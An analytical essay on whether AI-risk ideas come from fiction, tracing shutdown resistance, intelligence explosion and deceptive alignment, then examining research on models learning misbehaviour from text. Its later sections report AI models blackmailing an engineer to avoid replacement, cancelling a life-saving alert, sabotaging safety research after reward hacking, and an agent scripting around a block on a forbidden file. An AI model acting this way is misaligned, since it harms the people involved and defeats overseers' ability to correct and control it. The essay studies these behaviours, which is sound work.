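The oldest entry in Muehlhauser's timeline is *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in June 1863 in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. Samuel Butler, a young Englishman living in New Zealand, signed it "Cellarius". He observes that machines had developed from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, far faster than animals and plants had ever changed. Usefulness to people, he suggests, does for machines what natural selection does for living things. He adds that people are giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that this power will one day be to them what intellect has been to us. Butler concludes that machines will eventually hold "the real supremacy over the world".

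Butler expects the machines to look after us kindly, as we look after horses and dogs, because they would still need people to build and repair them. He nevertheless demands that every machine be destroyed, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun.

The premise came from Charles Darwin. Taylor and Dorin, who study the history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, report that Butler read *On the Origin of Species* shortly after arriving in New Zealand in 1859 and that it greatly influenced him. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he had already published a dialogue between a defender and a critic of Darwin's theory in the same newspaper in 1862. The takeover idea appeared as an argument before it appeared in fiction. Nine years after the letter, Butler put the argument into his novel *Erewhon* as "The Book of the Machines", a scholar's treatise that persuades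 a whole country to destroy its machinery.

Butler's argument was playful, however. In his letter he imagines steam engines courting, and Osborne records in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* that Darwin was offended. The argument also doesn't work well as a forecast, because animals compete with one another for food, while the clocks and steam engines of 1863 weren't competing with people for anything.

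Čapek's *R.U.R.* is the first work in Muehlhauser's timeline in which machines destroy the human race. The earliest comparable statement there by a scientist came almost forty years later, when Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that handing our problems to machines might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". Čapek's robots revolt partly because a scientist has altered them to be more like people, which is not a reason anyone now gives for expecting an AI catastrophe. Good does not repeat this or any other detail of the play. Because the two works share only the broad idea, the play's earlier date is little evidence that Good took the idea from it.

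In the 1951 lecture that cites *Erewhon*, Turing claims that thinking machines would outstrip us and concludes that we should "therefore" expect them to take control. But machines could outstrip us without taking control. Most of us obey governments that are less clever than some of their citizens, and a chess program that beats its owner gains no power over them. Turing cites the novel at the weakest point in his argument, which is better support for Heffernan's complaint that fiction stands in for proof than the mere fact that Turing had read Butler. We also can't be sure how seriously he meant the passage. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article on Turing's intelligent machines, takes it to be about our emotional response to building them, and emphasises that he was concerned with intellectuals who would be afraid of losing their jobs.

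Nine years later, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave reasons for the missing step. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues that people can lose control of machines no more intelligent than themselves, because a machine may act so fast that it finishes before they understand what it is doing. Wiener's evidence was a checkers (draughts) program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, could beat the person who had written it. He also compares machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both intelligent and obedient. He thinks complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible, and imagines clever Greek slaves managing their less intelligent Roman masters.

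Wiener names Butler too, and credits him with foreseeing the dominance of the machine. But he notes that the machines of Butler's time involved only power, while those of 1960 also did some thinking and communicating, so he refused to carry over the old assumptions about what machines could do. Someone who had taken the conclusion from *Erewhon* without thinking would have had no reason to make that correction. The argument about speed also holds without the novel, though it shows only that losing control is possible.

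### The literal-minded wish

A common worry about AI is that a system will do exactly what people asked for, with results that nobody wanted. The same idea appears in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which the Greek satirist Lucian told in the second century and Goethe made into a poem in 1797. In the poem, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop.

Wiener tells the story of the sorcerer's apprentice in his 1960 article, which he adapted from a lecture he had given the previous December. He adds that the boy might have drowned if he had needed to search his master's library for the spell to stop the broom. He also describes W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a talisman grants wishes. A man wishes for £200, and his son's employer brings him that sum as consolation after the son dies in the factory machinery. Wiener certainly knew these stories about wishes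 granted literally, because he uses them to explain his idea.

Wiener's own example is a bottle factory, with no magic involved. A company programs the factory for maximum productivity, and the owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener argues that when two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" pursue a common purpose, and communication between them about that purpose is incomplete, the results will be unsatisfactory. If people also can't interfere once the process has started, he says, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they really want.

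Wiener applied the same reasoning to war. A learning machine that controlled nuclear weapons would have to practise on war games, since fighting enough real wars to learn from might kill everyone. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might choose a policy that won on points but destroyed the nation. *WarGames*, a film about a military computer that treats nuclear war as a game, came out in 1983, more than twenty years after Wiener's lecture.

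Folk tales and Wiener's article seem to share the premise that instructions leave things out. People discovered this by giving instructions to one another. In Hanoi in 1902, the French colonial government paid a bounty for rats' tails, and some residents cut off the tails and released the rats, or bred rats for the bounty. The officials would have learned this lesson even if nobody had ever written a story about a genie.

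One of Wiener's examples also fits his point badly. He lists the genie of the *Arabian Nights* among the tales of literal-minded magic, but in his telling the genie has sworn to kill whoever frees him, so the danger is malice, not literal obedience. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument, which never relied on the genie, but it shows how easily people confuse the two dangers when they think in stories.

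Tales of wishes can also mislead us about how often real instructions go wrong. A wish that comes true as intended makes a dull story, so almost every wish in fiction goes wrong. Wiener's argument has a similar limit. He shows that disaster is likely if the communication is incomplete and nobody can intervene, but engineers have to work out how often both are true of a given machine. The enchanted broom is more like a program that maximises a number than like a chatbot that guesses what people mean and asks when it isn't sure.

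### The intelligence explosion

Good (1965) gave the idea of an intelligence explosion its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He defines such a machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good adds that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He finds it curious that people so seldom make this point outside science fiction.

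The remark shows that Good had met the idea in fiction by 1965, but his earlier papers develop the argument without referring to fiction. In 1959 he wrote that an "explosion" would clearly occur once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how people might build such a machine. He thought the hard part would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. We could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. We could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. A note traces the word "explosive" back to a page in a statistical journal in 1951.

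John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, had similar thoughts in the 1940s. In 1949 lectures that Muehlhauser quotes, he argued from the theory of automata, not from stories, that machines below a certain level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves. Above that level, they can build more complex ones, and the process can become "explosive". He was describing complexity in general, and Grba reports that he considered and rejected the idea of runaway AI.

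A version of this idea had already appeared in fiction, in John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932), where machines keep designing better machines. Good may have read it or similar stories before 1951, but his published work doesn't settle whether he did.

The only part of Good's 1965 paper that openly comes from a story is an objection to his argument. Good recalls a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one. He had raised this problem in 1962 without mentioning a story, writing that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself, and had suggested that it could improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Someone who had simply absorbed the idea of an intelligence explosion from fiction, and wanted to believe it, would have had little reason to bring up a story in which it fails to happen.

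The argument doesn't depend on the fiction, but it has a gap, because Good's definition doesn't establish whether each generation of machines would gain more or less than the last. Suppose the first machine is 10 points better than people on some scale, and each new generation adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never reaches 20. If each generation instead adds 10 per cent more than the last, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and the total grows without limit. Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but he also guessed that all this would happen by 1978, which is a reason to treat his odds with some caution.

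Good, who had published the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), as did the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name credits "Minsky and Good" with the discovery that made its computer possible. The film's computer, HAL, therefore drew on scientists' ideas.

### Resistance to being switched off

People usually name HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as the source of the fear that a machine will refuse to let us switch it off. When the two astronauts who are awake decide that HAL may be faulty and plan to disconnect it, it reads their lips, kills one of them and tries to lock the other outside the ship. HAL says the mission is too important to put at risk, but while the survivor is disconnecting it, it also says it is afraid.

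The worry about the off switch is older than the film. In a 1951 talk that Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing wondered where we would be if machines came to think more intelligently than we do. He added that we would feel greatly humbled even if we kept control of them, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He thought that keeping control might not be possible, though he did not claim that the machines would resist. Butler had considered a different way the switch could fail. In his letter, nobody can destroy the machines because people have come to depend on them. The machines need do nothing to protect themselves, and Butler gave no reason to think they would want to.

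Two years after the film, Good wrote that switching off the power was "not as simple as that". In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he imagines an ultraintelligent machine that recommends its own operators, suggests paying them well, and prefers older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It later replaces them with robots and has its opponents ridiculed, then imprisoned. Good had advised on the film and may have had HAL in mind. But HAL kills crew members, whereas Good's machine gets its way through staffing decisions, so he does not seem to have taken the method from the film.

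The fullest early argument is Stephen Omohundro's paper "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). Omohundro, an American computer scientist, takes the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. His reasoning on this point runs roughly as follows:

1. The robot chooses the actions that best serve its goal.
2. It can play no chess while it is switched off.
3. So staying on serves its goal, as it would serve almost any other goal.
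4. So unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will try to prevent anyone from switching it off.

*2001: A Space Odyssey* was forty years old when Omohundro published "The Basic AI Drives" in 2008, and he had almost certainly seen it or at least heard of HAL. But his argument does not depend on an AI feeling fear, as HAL does. It resembles only HAL's claim that the mission is too important to let Dave jeopardize it, which the screenplay could have left out without changing the plot.

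Grba objects to similar reasoning in Bostrom's work because he sees no reason to think that software designed to pursue a fixed goal would define the concept of domination for itself and adopt it as its ultimate purpose. This would be a good reply to a film in which computers want to rule, but Omohundro's robot never adopts staying switched on as an ultimate purpose. Its only goal is to play chess, and it protects its power supply so that it can keep playing.

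A better objection is that a system may not pursue a goal the way the argument assumes. A program that answers one question and then stops gains nothing by running tomorrow, and a designer could try to build a system that has no preference about being switched off. Omohundro allows for special precautions, and his argument is better as a warning of what could happen than as proof that it must. Researchers can now test whether models resist being switched off, so nobody has to rely on the argument or the film alone.

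HAL may still have affected which possibilities researchers considered. People who grew up with *2001: A Space Odyssey* would think of a machine that resists being switched off sooner than one that people keep running because a pension fund depends on it. Butler described something like this dependence in 1863, but hardly any films have used the idea.

### Deception during training

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and four colleagues published "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems". They used the term "deceptive alignment" for a model that has a different goal from the intended one and behaves well during training so that training won't change that goal.

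Training adjusts a model whenever its behaviour scores badly. If a model has acquired a goal that its trainers did not intend and acts on it during training, they will change the model. The paper lists three conditions under which the model would do better by pretending to have the intended goal: it must care about what happens after the next adjustment, know that it is in training and what its trainers want, and expect the threat of adjustment to end one day. Such a model would produce the behaviour that its trainers reward until it was safe to stop.

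Stories about machines that hide their intentions are much older. In Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1*, the program fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Bostrom's nonfiction book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI that cooperates only while it is weak. I know of no evidence that Hubinger or his colleagues had read Ryan's novel. They probably knew Bostrom's book, which almost everyone in the field had read, so they could have taken the general idea from it.

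The novel contains nothing like the 2019 argument. P1 is hiding from people who want to destroy it, whereas Hubinger's model is responding to the method that produced it. His argument starts from a premise that applies wherever someone selects on test results. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers installed that software deliberately, and the 2019 paper examines whether training could produce something similar without anyone intending it.

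The argument still doesn't establish whether training is more likely to find a deceptive model or an honest one. It shows that a deceptive model would score well, but an honest model would too. The paper acknowledges this gap and, unlike a thriller, states the conditions its argument depends on. If one of them fails, as it would for a model that cares only about its current task, the model has no reason to pretend.

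### The five histories side by side

| Idea | First known statement | Genre | Did the theorist know the fiction? | Relation that fits best | Does the argument stand without the story? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine takeover | Butler, 1863 | Satirical letter, then a novel | Yes. Turing and Wiener both name Butler | Argument first, then fiction, then science | Yes, but Turing's step from cleverness to control needed further reasons |
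| Literal-minded wish | Ancient tales | Folk tale | Yes. Wiener retells several | Shared premise | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion | Campbell's story, 1932; Good's notes of 1951 and 1959 | Short story; scientific papers | Yes by 1965, unknown before | Argument first, or a shared premise | Yes, if improvement doesn't get too hard |
| Resistance to shutdown | Turing's doubt, 1951; HAL, 1968 | Talk; film | Almost certainly | Fiction drawing on scientists, then influencing attention | Yes, for systems with lasting goals |
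| Deception during training | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | Scientific paper | Unknown for the novel *P1* | Argument first | Yes, if its conditions hold |

The table has no row in which a theorist took a conclusion from a story and only later found an argument for it. But a table of ideas that are prominent now would favour theorists even if most early ideas about AI had come from magazines. These ideas are prominent partly because someone worked out an argument for them, and ideas that never acquired one, such as robots that rebel because they are tired of being servants, have dropped out of the serious literature. We can therefore learn little from these histories about how reliable science fiction is as a source. They are still relevant to whether people who hold these particular beliefs today can only be relying on fiction.

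### Religion and money as rival origins

Some critics trace the ideas to religion instead. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which progress becomes so fast that people and machines merge and ordinary history ends. Grba describes it as a fusion of religion with love of technology, and notes that people mock it as "the rapture of the geeks". On this account, people who no longer believe in the Last Judgment have replaced it with a technological version that also has a coming transformation, the hope of immortality and a few people who see it approaching.

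The resemblance is closest in the hopeful version. Grba himself describes the singularity as a benevolent merger, while the people who warn about AI deny that anyone can count on benevolence. But the warnings share some of the same features. Good's 1962 paper predicts an end to disease and a route to world government, gives a date, and calls the result a "deus ex machina" (god from a machine).

The objection to precedents applies here too. Religions have foretold the end of the world by fire, flood, plague, war and ice, so almost any prediction of disaster will resemble one of them. A feature that only the religious version needs, such as a chosen group that will be saved, would be better evidence. Wiener's bottle factory has no such feature, and neither does Hubinger's list of conditions. Good based his cost estimate on the number of neurons in the brain, and warned readers that his expectations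 might be wrong. According to an extract on Gizmodo from a book by James Barrat, he did not believe in God but kept a small probability that God exists, so that new evidence could in principle change his mind. Such openness to evidence is unusual in a prophet, though it proves nothing about his unconscious motives.

The commercial account, that companies promote the danger to make their products seem powerful, does not explain where the ideas came from. Butler, Turing and Wiener had no AI products to sell, and the companies now accused of exaggerating did not exist when those three wrote. Grba writes that the study of existential risks gained prominence and financial backing from the technology industry only in the first two decades of this century, by which time most of the arguments were decades old.

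Money more plausibly explains why the ideas spread than where they came from. Funders can pay for institutes, conferences and fellowships, and salaries attract clever people to a subject. This gives outsiders a reason to put less weight on the number of experts who are worried.

In his 1965 paper, Good wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and also that the machine might not be docile. Critics suppose that when today's companies warn about AI while hurrying to build it, the warning must be a form of advertising. But Good held both views before there was an AI industry to advertise. People can hold them sincerely, although this doesn't show that every chief executive who expresses them does.

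### Origin, spread and present support

Some of the main AI risk ideas appeared in stories before they appeared in scientific writing, including human extinction, wishes that go wrong and machines that design better machines. But Butler made his argument about machine takeover before he wrote his novel, and the idea of deception during training comes from machine learning. Theorists who mentioned stories also gave reasons for their claims, with the partial exception of Turing's step from clever machines to machines in charge.

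The critics have a stronger case about fiction's role in spreading these ideas. Heffernan describes a cycle in which Kubrick consulted computer scientists and his film then shaped research in their field. Grba adds that teachers have built college courses on AI around science fiction, and that fiction can make certain concepts attractive to scientists whether or not those concepts are valid. In a lecture on whether there is danger ahead, even Wilks, an AI researcher, introduces superintelligence through Good, Turing and HAL within a few lines. None of this measures how many people came to fear AI through fiction, and Brewer's survey found little connection between watching science fiction and attitudes to AI. Still, far more people have probably met the off-switch problem through HAL than through Omohundro's paper.

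This history can't settle whether the beliefs have good support today. It shows that a sceptic can examine the argument for each of the five ideas without discussing any story, but not that the arguments are good. Their quality depends on facts about machines, such as whether each improvement makes the next one harder and whether trained systems acquire lasting goals.

A critic can usefully look through the record for a step that relied on a story instead of a reason. The step from losing control of machines to human extinction is a good place to start, since for nearly forty years after Čapek it appeared mainly in fiction, and Good mentioned extermination in 1959 without explaining why machines would do it. The Singularity Institute, the research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, later offered an explanation. It dismissed the "robot rebellion" of resentful machines as science fiction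 and argued that the danger was an indifferent AI, which might use the scarce resources people need to survive for something else. The institute's obvious interest in distancing itself from the films has no bearing on whether this explanation is right. Someone who doubts it can ask which resources a machine would need, how it would get them, and why nobody would stop it in time.

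## AI systems that learn from stories about AI

Companies train large language models, the programs behind Claude and ChatGPT, on enormous collections of text, including novels, film scripts and arguments about dangerous machines. If the models imitate this text, stories about AI could help cause the behaviour they describe. Samuel Butler's 1863 letter about machines could not affect steam engines in this way.

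### How a story could help to make itself true

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict how a piece of text continues, so to continue a detective novel well it has to produce what the detective would say next. In post-training, the developers adjust it to answer questions helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* proposes that post-training mostly refines a character the model already learned to play in pretraining. On this account, people who use Claude are talking to a character called the Assistant. AI characters come with what Anthropic calls "baggage" from fictional AIs such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Anthropic is confident that the persona account describes an important part of how current assistants work, but less sure that it is the whole explanation or that it will hold for systems with longer post-training.

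In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave this worry its usual name, self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what an AI system's developers intended, and it is self-fulfilling if text predicting it helps to bring it about. Turner is also concerned about nonfiction. His main example is a model that learns to predict a blog post saying that powerful models will probably have bad goals, and becomes more likely to have bad goals itself.

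In one experiment, researchers trained a model further on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes this result and a more worrying one from a commercial system. While training Claude 4, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, and had to train it further to remove the behaviour. This is good evidence that text about AI can change how an AI system behaves, although the text in Anthropic's case was research transcripts rather than a film.

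Turner told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", although he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that the misbehaviour researchers have found in models closely matches what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may look only for what they expect to find, or the predictions may have taught the models to misbehave. A correct forecast usually supports the theory behind it, but much less so if the forecast helped cause the event.

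### The blackmail tests

The best-known misbehaviour of this kind comes from a test that Anthropic published in 2025. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company and encouraged it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. The emails showed that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Its only real options were to accept being replaced or to threaten to expose the affair.

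Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in scenarios like this. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more extreme scenario, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life.

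These figures do not estimate how often AI systems blackmail people. The researchers said they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, while real deployments usually offer other options. They called the emergency scenario "extremely contrived". Anthropic has not seen the blackmail in actual use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026).

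The scenario also resembles a thriller in which a machine learns that it is about to be shut down and the man responsible has a secret. Anyone who has read a few thrillers would guess that the emails mention the affair so that the machine can use it against him. A model that predicts how text continues might produce the threat because such stories usually include one.

### Three explanations for the blackmail

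In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic considered three explanations for this behaviour. The training meant to make Claude well behaved might have rewarded it by accident. Other training, such as practice at coding, might have had bad side effects. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model returned to patterns from pretraining. They think the gaps are largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training material consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail test the model operated an email account on its own.

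Part of the evidence comes from a variant of a test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it also misbehaved fairly often under its own name. This suggests that safety training had become attached to a character called Claude, and that a model playing another AI drew on something else. The result doesn't show that this other source was science fiction.

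The researchers then used other models to generate stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. The stories were clearly fictional and were not about blackmail. Training the model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests. Training on a larger collection, which combined documents about the constitution with stories of well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement from the constitutional documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers.

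These results show that fiction can improve a model's behaviour, but not that fiction caused the misbehaviour. A remedy need not reverse the cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that were not caused by a lack of aspirin. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misbehaviour in the tests almost to zero without stories, by training the model on three million tokens of chats in which an AI gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very like those in the tests reduced the rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. Whatever caused the blackmail, the model seems to have lacked an understanding of how the Assistant should reason when nobody is chatting with it.

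The case against the rival explanations is also incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues reject them partly because behaviour continued to improve during reinforcement learning, even in a model that had not studied the constitution. But the experiment used only harmlessness training tasks, which they expected to be the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. It therefore provides little evidence about whether rewarding a model for solving coding problems makes its behaviour worse.

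The researchers say that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. Anthropic's public statement was less guarded and blamed mainly "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). The team had not trained a Claude model without such text to see whether it would still blackmail anyone.

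Anthropic has reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scores zero on the blackmail test. The zeros for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are weaker evidence of good behaviour in general, because the company had trained both on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Opus 4.5 was not trained on scenarios like those in the test, so its zero is better evidence.

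### Models trained with and without writing about AI

The most direct test of the causal claim comes from outside the big companies. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues, mostly from the research group Geodesic and British universities, trained small language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on about 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text. For another, they removed general writing about AI and passages that portray non-human minds, including HAL, in a bad light. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other.

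The researchers then gave the models, acting as AI assistants, 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. The misaligned action would usually help an AI to survive, gain resources or avoid shutdown. Some scenarios covered the same subjects as the invented documents, while others came from textbooks and covered different ones.

| What the model read in pretraining | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
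|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Writing about AI made these models choose misaligned actions more often. Filtering it out of their training data lowered the rate of such choices by 14 percentage points in one set of scenarios and 18 in the other. Most of the misaligned choices remained in both sets, so text about AI can't be the only cause. The filter removed news and research along with fiction, and the invented documents ranged from film plots to research papers, so the experiment doesn't show how much novels and films contributed.

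Adding documents about badly behaved AIs had a weak effect. It raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points in matching scenarios and not at all in others, where choosing at random would give a rate of 50 per cent in either case. After post-training, the model that had read these documents behaved better than the one that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which lasted through post-training. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model that had read ordinary text.

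Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per version, and answering a two-choice question is much easier than running an email account. The experiment shows that the mechanism exists in small models, and Anthropic's work shows that adding good examples helps in large ones, but neither team measured the effect of removing fiction alone.

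The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems escape control, thinks the effect of such stories on AI systems will matter little in practice. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, because critics had accused them of teaching future systems to rebel. Their article *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training influences a model's values more than pretraining does. It cites Claude, which behaves mostly like a helpful assistant and hardly at all like the Terminator, although its training data includes plenty about both. It also discusses an earlier Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on fake documents saying that it constantly cheats on its tasks. Claude did cheat more, but even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

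This fits what happened to the small models that read about badly behaved AIs, but not the blackmail, since Claude Opus 4 had been through extensive post-training. Both could be explained if post-training mainly shapes a model's behavior in the kinds of situation it covers, and pretraining does so elsewhere. A company would then have to worry about stories in the pretraining data mainly when it gives a model a new kind of job.

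### When fiction causes both the belief and the fact

Debunking a belief by pointing to its origin works only if the cause of the belief is independent of whether the belief is true. Earlier stories about technology met this condition because they didn't affect how the technology behaved, just as a film about a comet has no effect on comets. If language models learn to misbehave partly from robot stories, the condition fails, because the same stories help to explain both why filmgoers expect AI to misbehave and why it does.

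This does not make the filmgoer's fear reasonable. If a horoscope announces that a bank will fail, and enough readers believe it and withdraw their money, the bank will fail. A reader who believed the horoscope will have been right, partly because of the horoscope itself, but she had no good reason for her belief until she learned that other readers were withdrawing their money. Likewise, the fear that a film produces is not evidence about AI, but the experiments on what models learn from text are, and they count equally for someone who has never seen a robot film.

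The reader who gave AI a 17 per cent chance of escaping control, after discounting her films, could allow for the influence of stories on AI systems without restoring the films' full effect on her estimate. Suppose she thinks there is a one in five chance that stories will influence the behaviour of powerful systems, and that this would raise the chance of an escape from 17 to 30 per cent. Her new estimate is 0.8 × 17 plus 0.2 × 30, or about 20 per cent, only about three points higher.

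Imitation would also change which parts of a story deserve attention. There is a good case for ignoring a film villain's resentment when predicting how machines in general will behave, because the writer added it for the audience. But a language model trained on the story could imitate the resentment, for example by sending a threatening email, without feeling anything.

Thubron (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* that after Anthropic published its explanation, Elon Musk asked on X, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky, and added that he might be to blame too. This is fair enough as a joke about responsibility, but it doesn't support the view that the warnings were baseless. If Yudkowsky's writing helped to make models misbehave, then models do misbehave, and developers did not know how to prevent it. Turner added a note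 to his essay saying that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions, and that developers should change how they train AI instead. One of his readers pointed out that if training on unfiltered human text is dangerous, people have to discuss misaligned AI to find that out.

### Imitation or goal-seeking

If the imitation theory is correct, the blackmail tests do not prove that capable systems will resist being switched off. Omohundro argues that this resistance follows from having a goal. A model that blackmails an engineer because it is imitating the plots of thrillers does not confirm his argument, though the argument may still be correct.

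Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance to the theory that models seek goals in Omohundro's way, and thinks blackmail in the test is 90 per cent likely if the theory is true and 5 per cent likely if it is false. Seeing the blackmail raises her credence in the theory to about 82 per cent. Now suppose she also considers the imitation theory, gives it a 20 per cent chance too, and thinks it also makes blackmail 90 per cent likely. She gives the remaining 60 per cent to neither theory being right, in which case blackmail is still 5 per cent likely. The same result now leaves goal-seeking and imitation at about 46 per cent each. The test is still strong evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't favour either theory over the other.

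The agreement between models from different companies doesn't settle the matter either, because the companies train on much the same internet and imitation would produce the same agreement. Anthropic's researchers took the agreement as a sign that the risk is more fundamental than one company's methods.

The models' own explanations are weak evidence that they are pursuing goals rather than imitating AIs that do. In one example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model reasons that its goal is to serve American interests, that it can't do so once the company shuts it down, and that it therefore has to act. Omohundro made the same argument about a chess-playing robot. A model that imitates a goal-seeking AI will imitate that AI's reasoning too, and its training data may include papers that set out the argument. The prompt also gave the model its goal.

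A science-fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article thinks that looking for the cause in fiction gets things backwards. He argues that AIs in novels and real AIs misbehave for the same reason, which is that gaining power and avoiding shutdown help with almost any plan. A commenter on Turner's essay noted that Turner quotes a passage about HAL as a strong influence on a model but leaves out the next strongest passage. The commenter thinks the omitted passage shows that a model can understand self-preservation without fictional examples. Others there argued that a much more capable system would rediscover deception even if it had been kept from reading about it. These are reasons to expect goal-seeking in future systems, but they don't show that it produced the blackmail in 2025.

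It also would not help the engineer to learn that the model was only imitating. The Next Web makes this point about the fictional executive in Anthropic's scenario, who receives the same letter either way. But whether the model is imitating or pursuing goals matters for predicting its behavior and correcting it. Better stories and documents may remove the behavior if it comes from imitation, whereas a model pursuing goals might learn from the same documents how to sound trustworthy.

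### Misbehaviour learned from reward

Some misbehaviour has a cause that doesn't depend on stories about AI. Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the task, as when a program passes a test by altering the test. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also made it misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research and expressing a desire for world domination. When they explicitly asked the model to cheat during training, the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

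The cheating began with reward, but the desire for world domination looks like something from a film. Anthropic's explanation is that the model infers what kind of character it is playing. Someone who cheats on a task may be malicious, but someone who cheats because the teacher asked is only following instructions, like a child playing a bully in a school play. If this is right, reward can push a model towards a character it learned from fiction, and the explanations based on reward and fiction partly describe different steps in the same process.

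Other cases owe less to any character. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that July seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test scored them. Few novelists would give a rebellious machine that motive. The AI Futures Project describes an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited a critical file despite an instruction not to. When the company blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get round the block, then tried to persuade human users to make the change for it. The simplest explanation is that training had rewarded it for finishing tasks. Developers can also produce a reward-seeking system on purpose. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes one example, but deliberate training doesn't show how often ordinary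 training produces such systems by accident.

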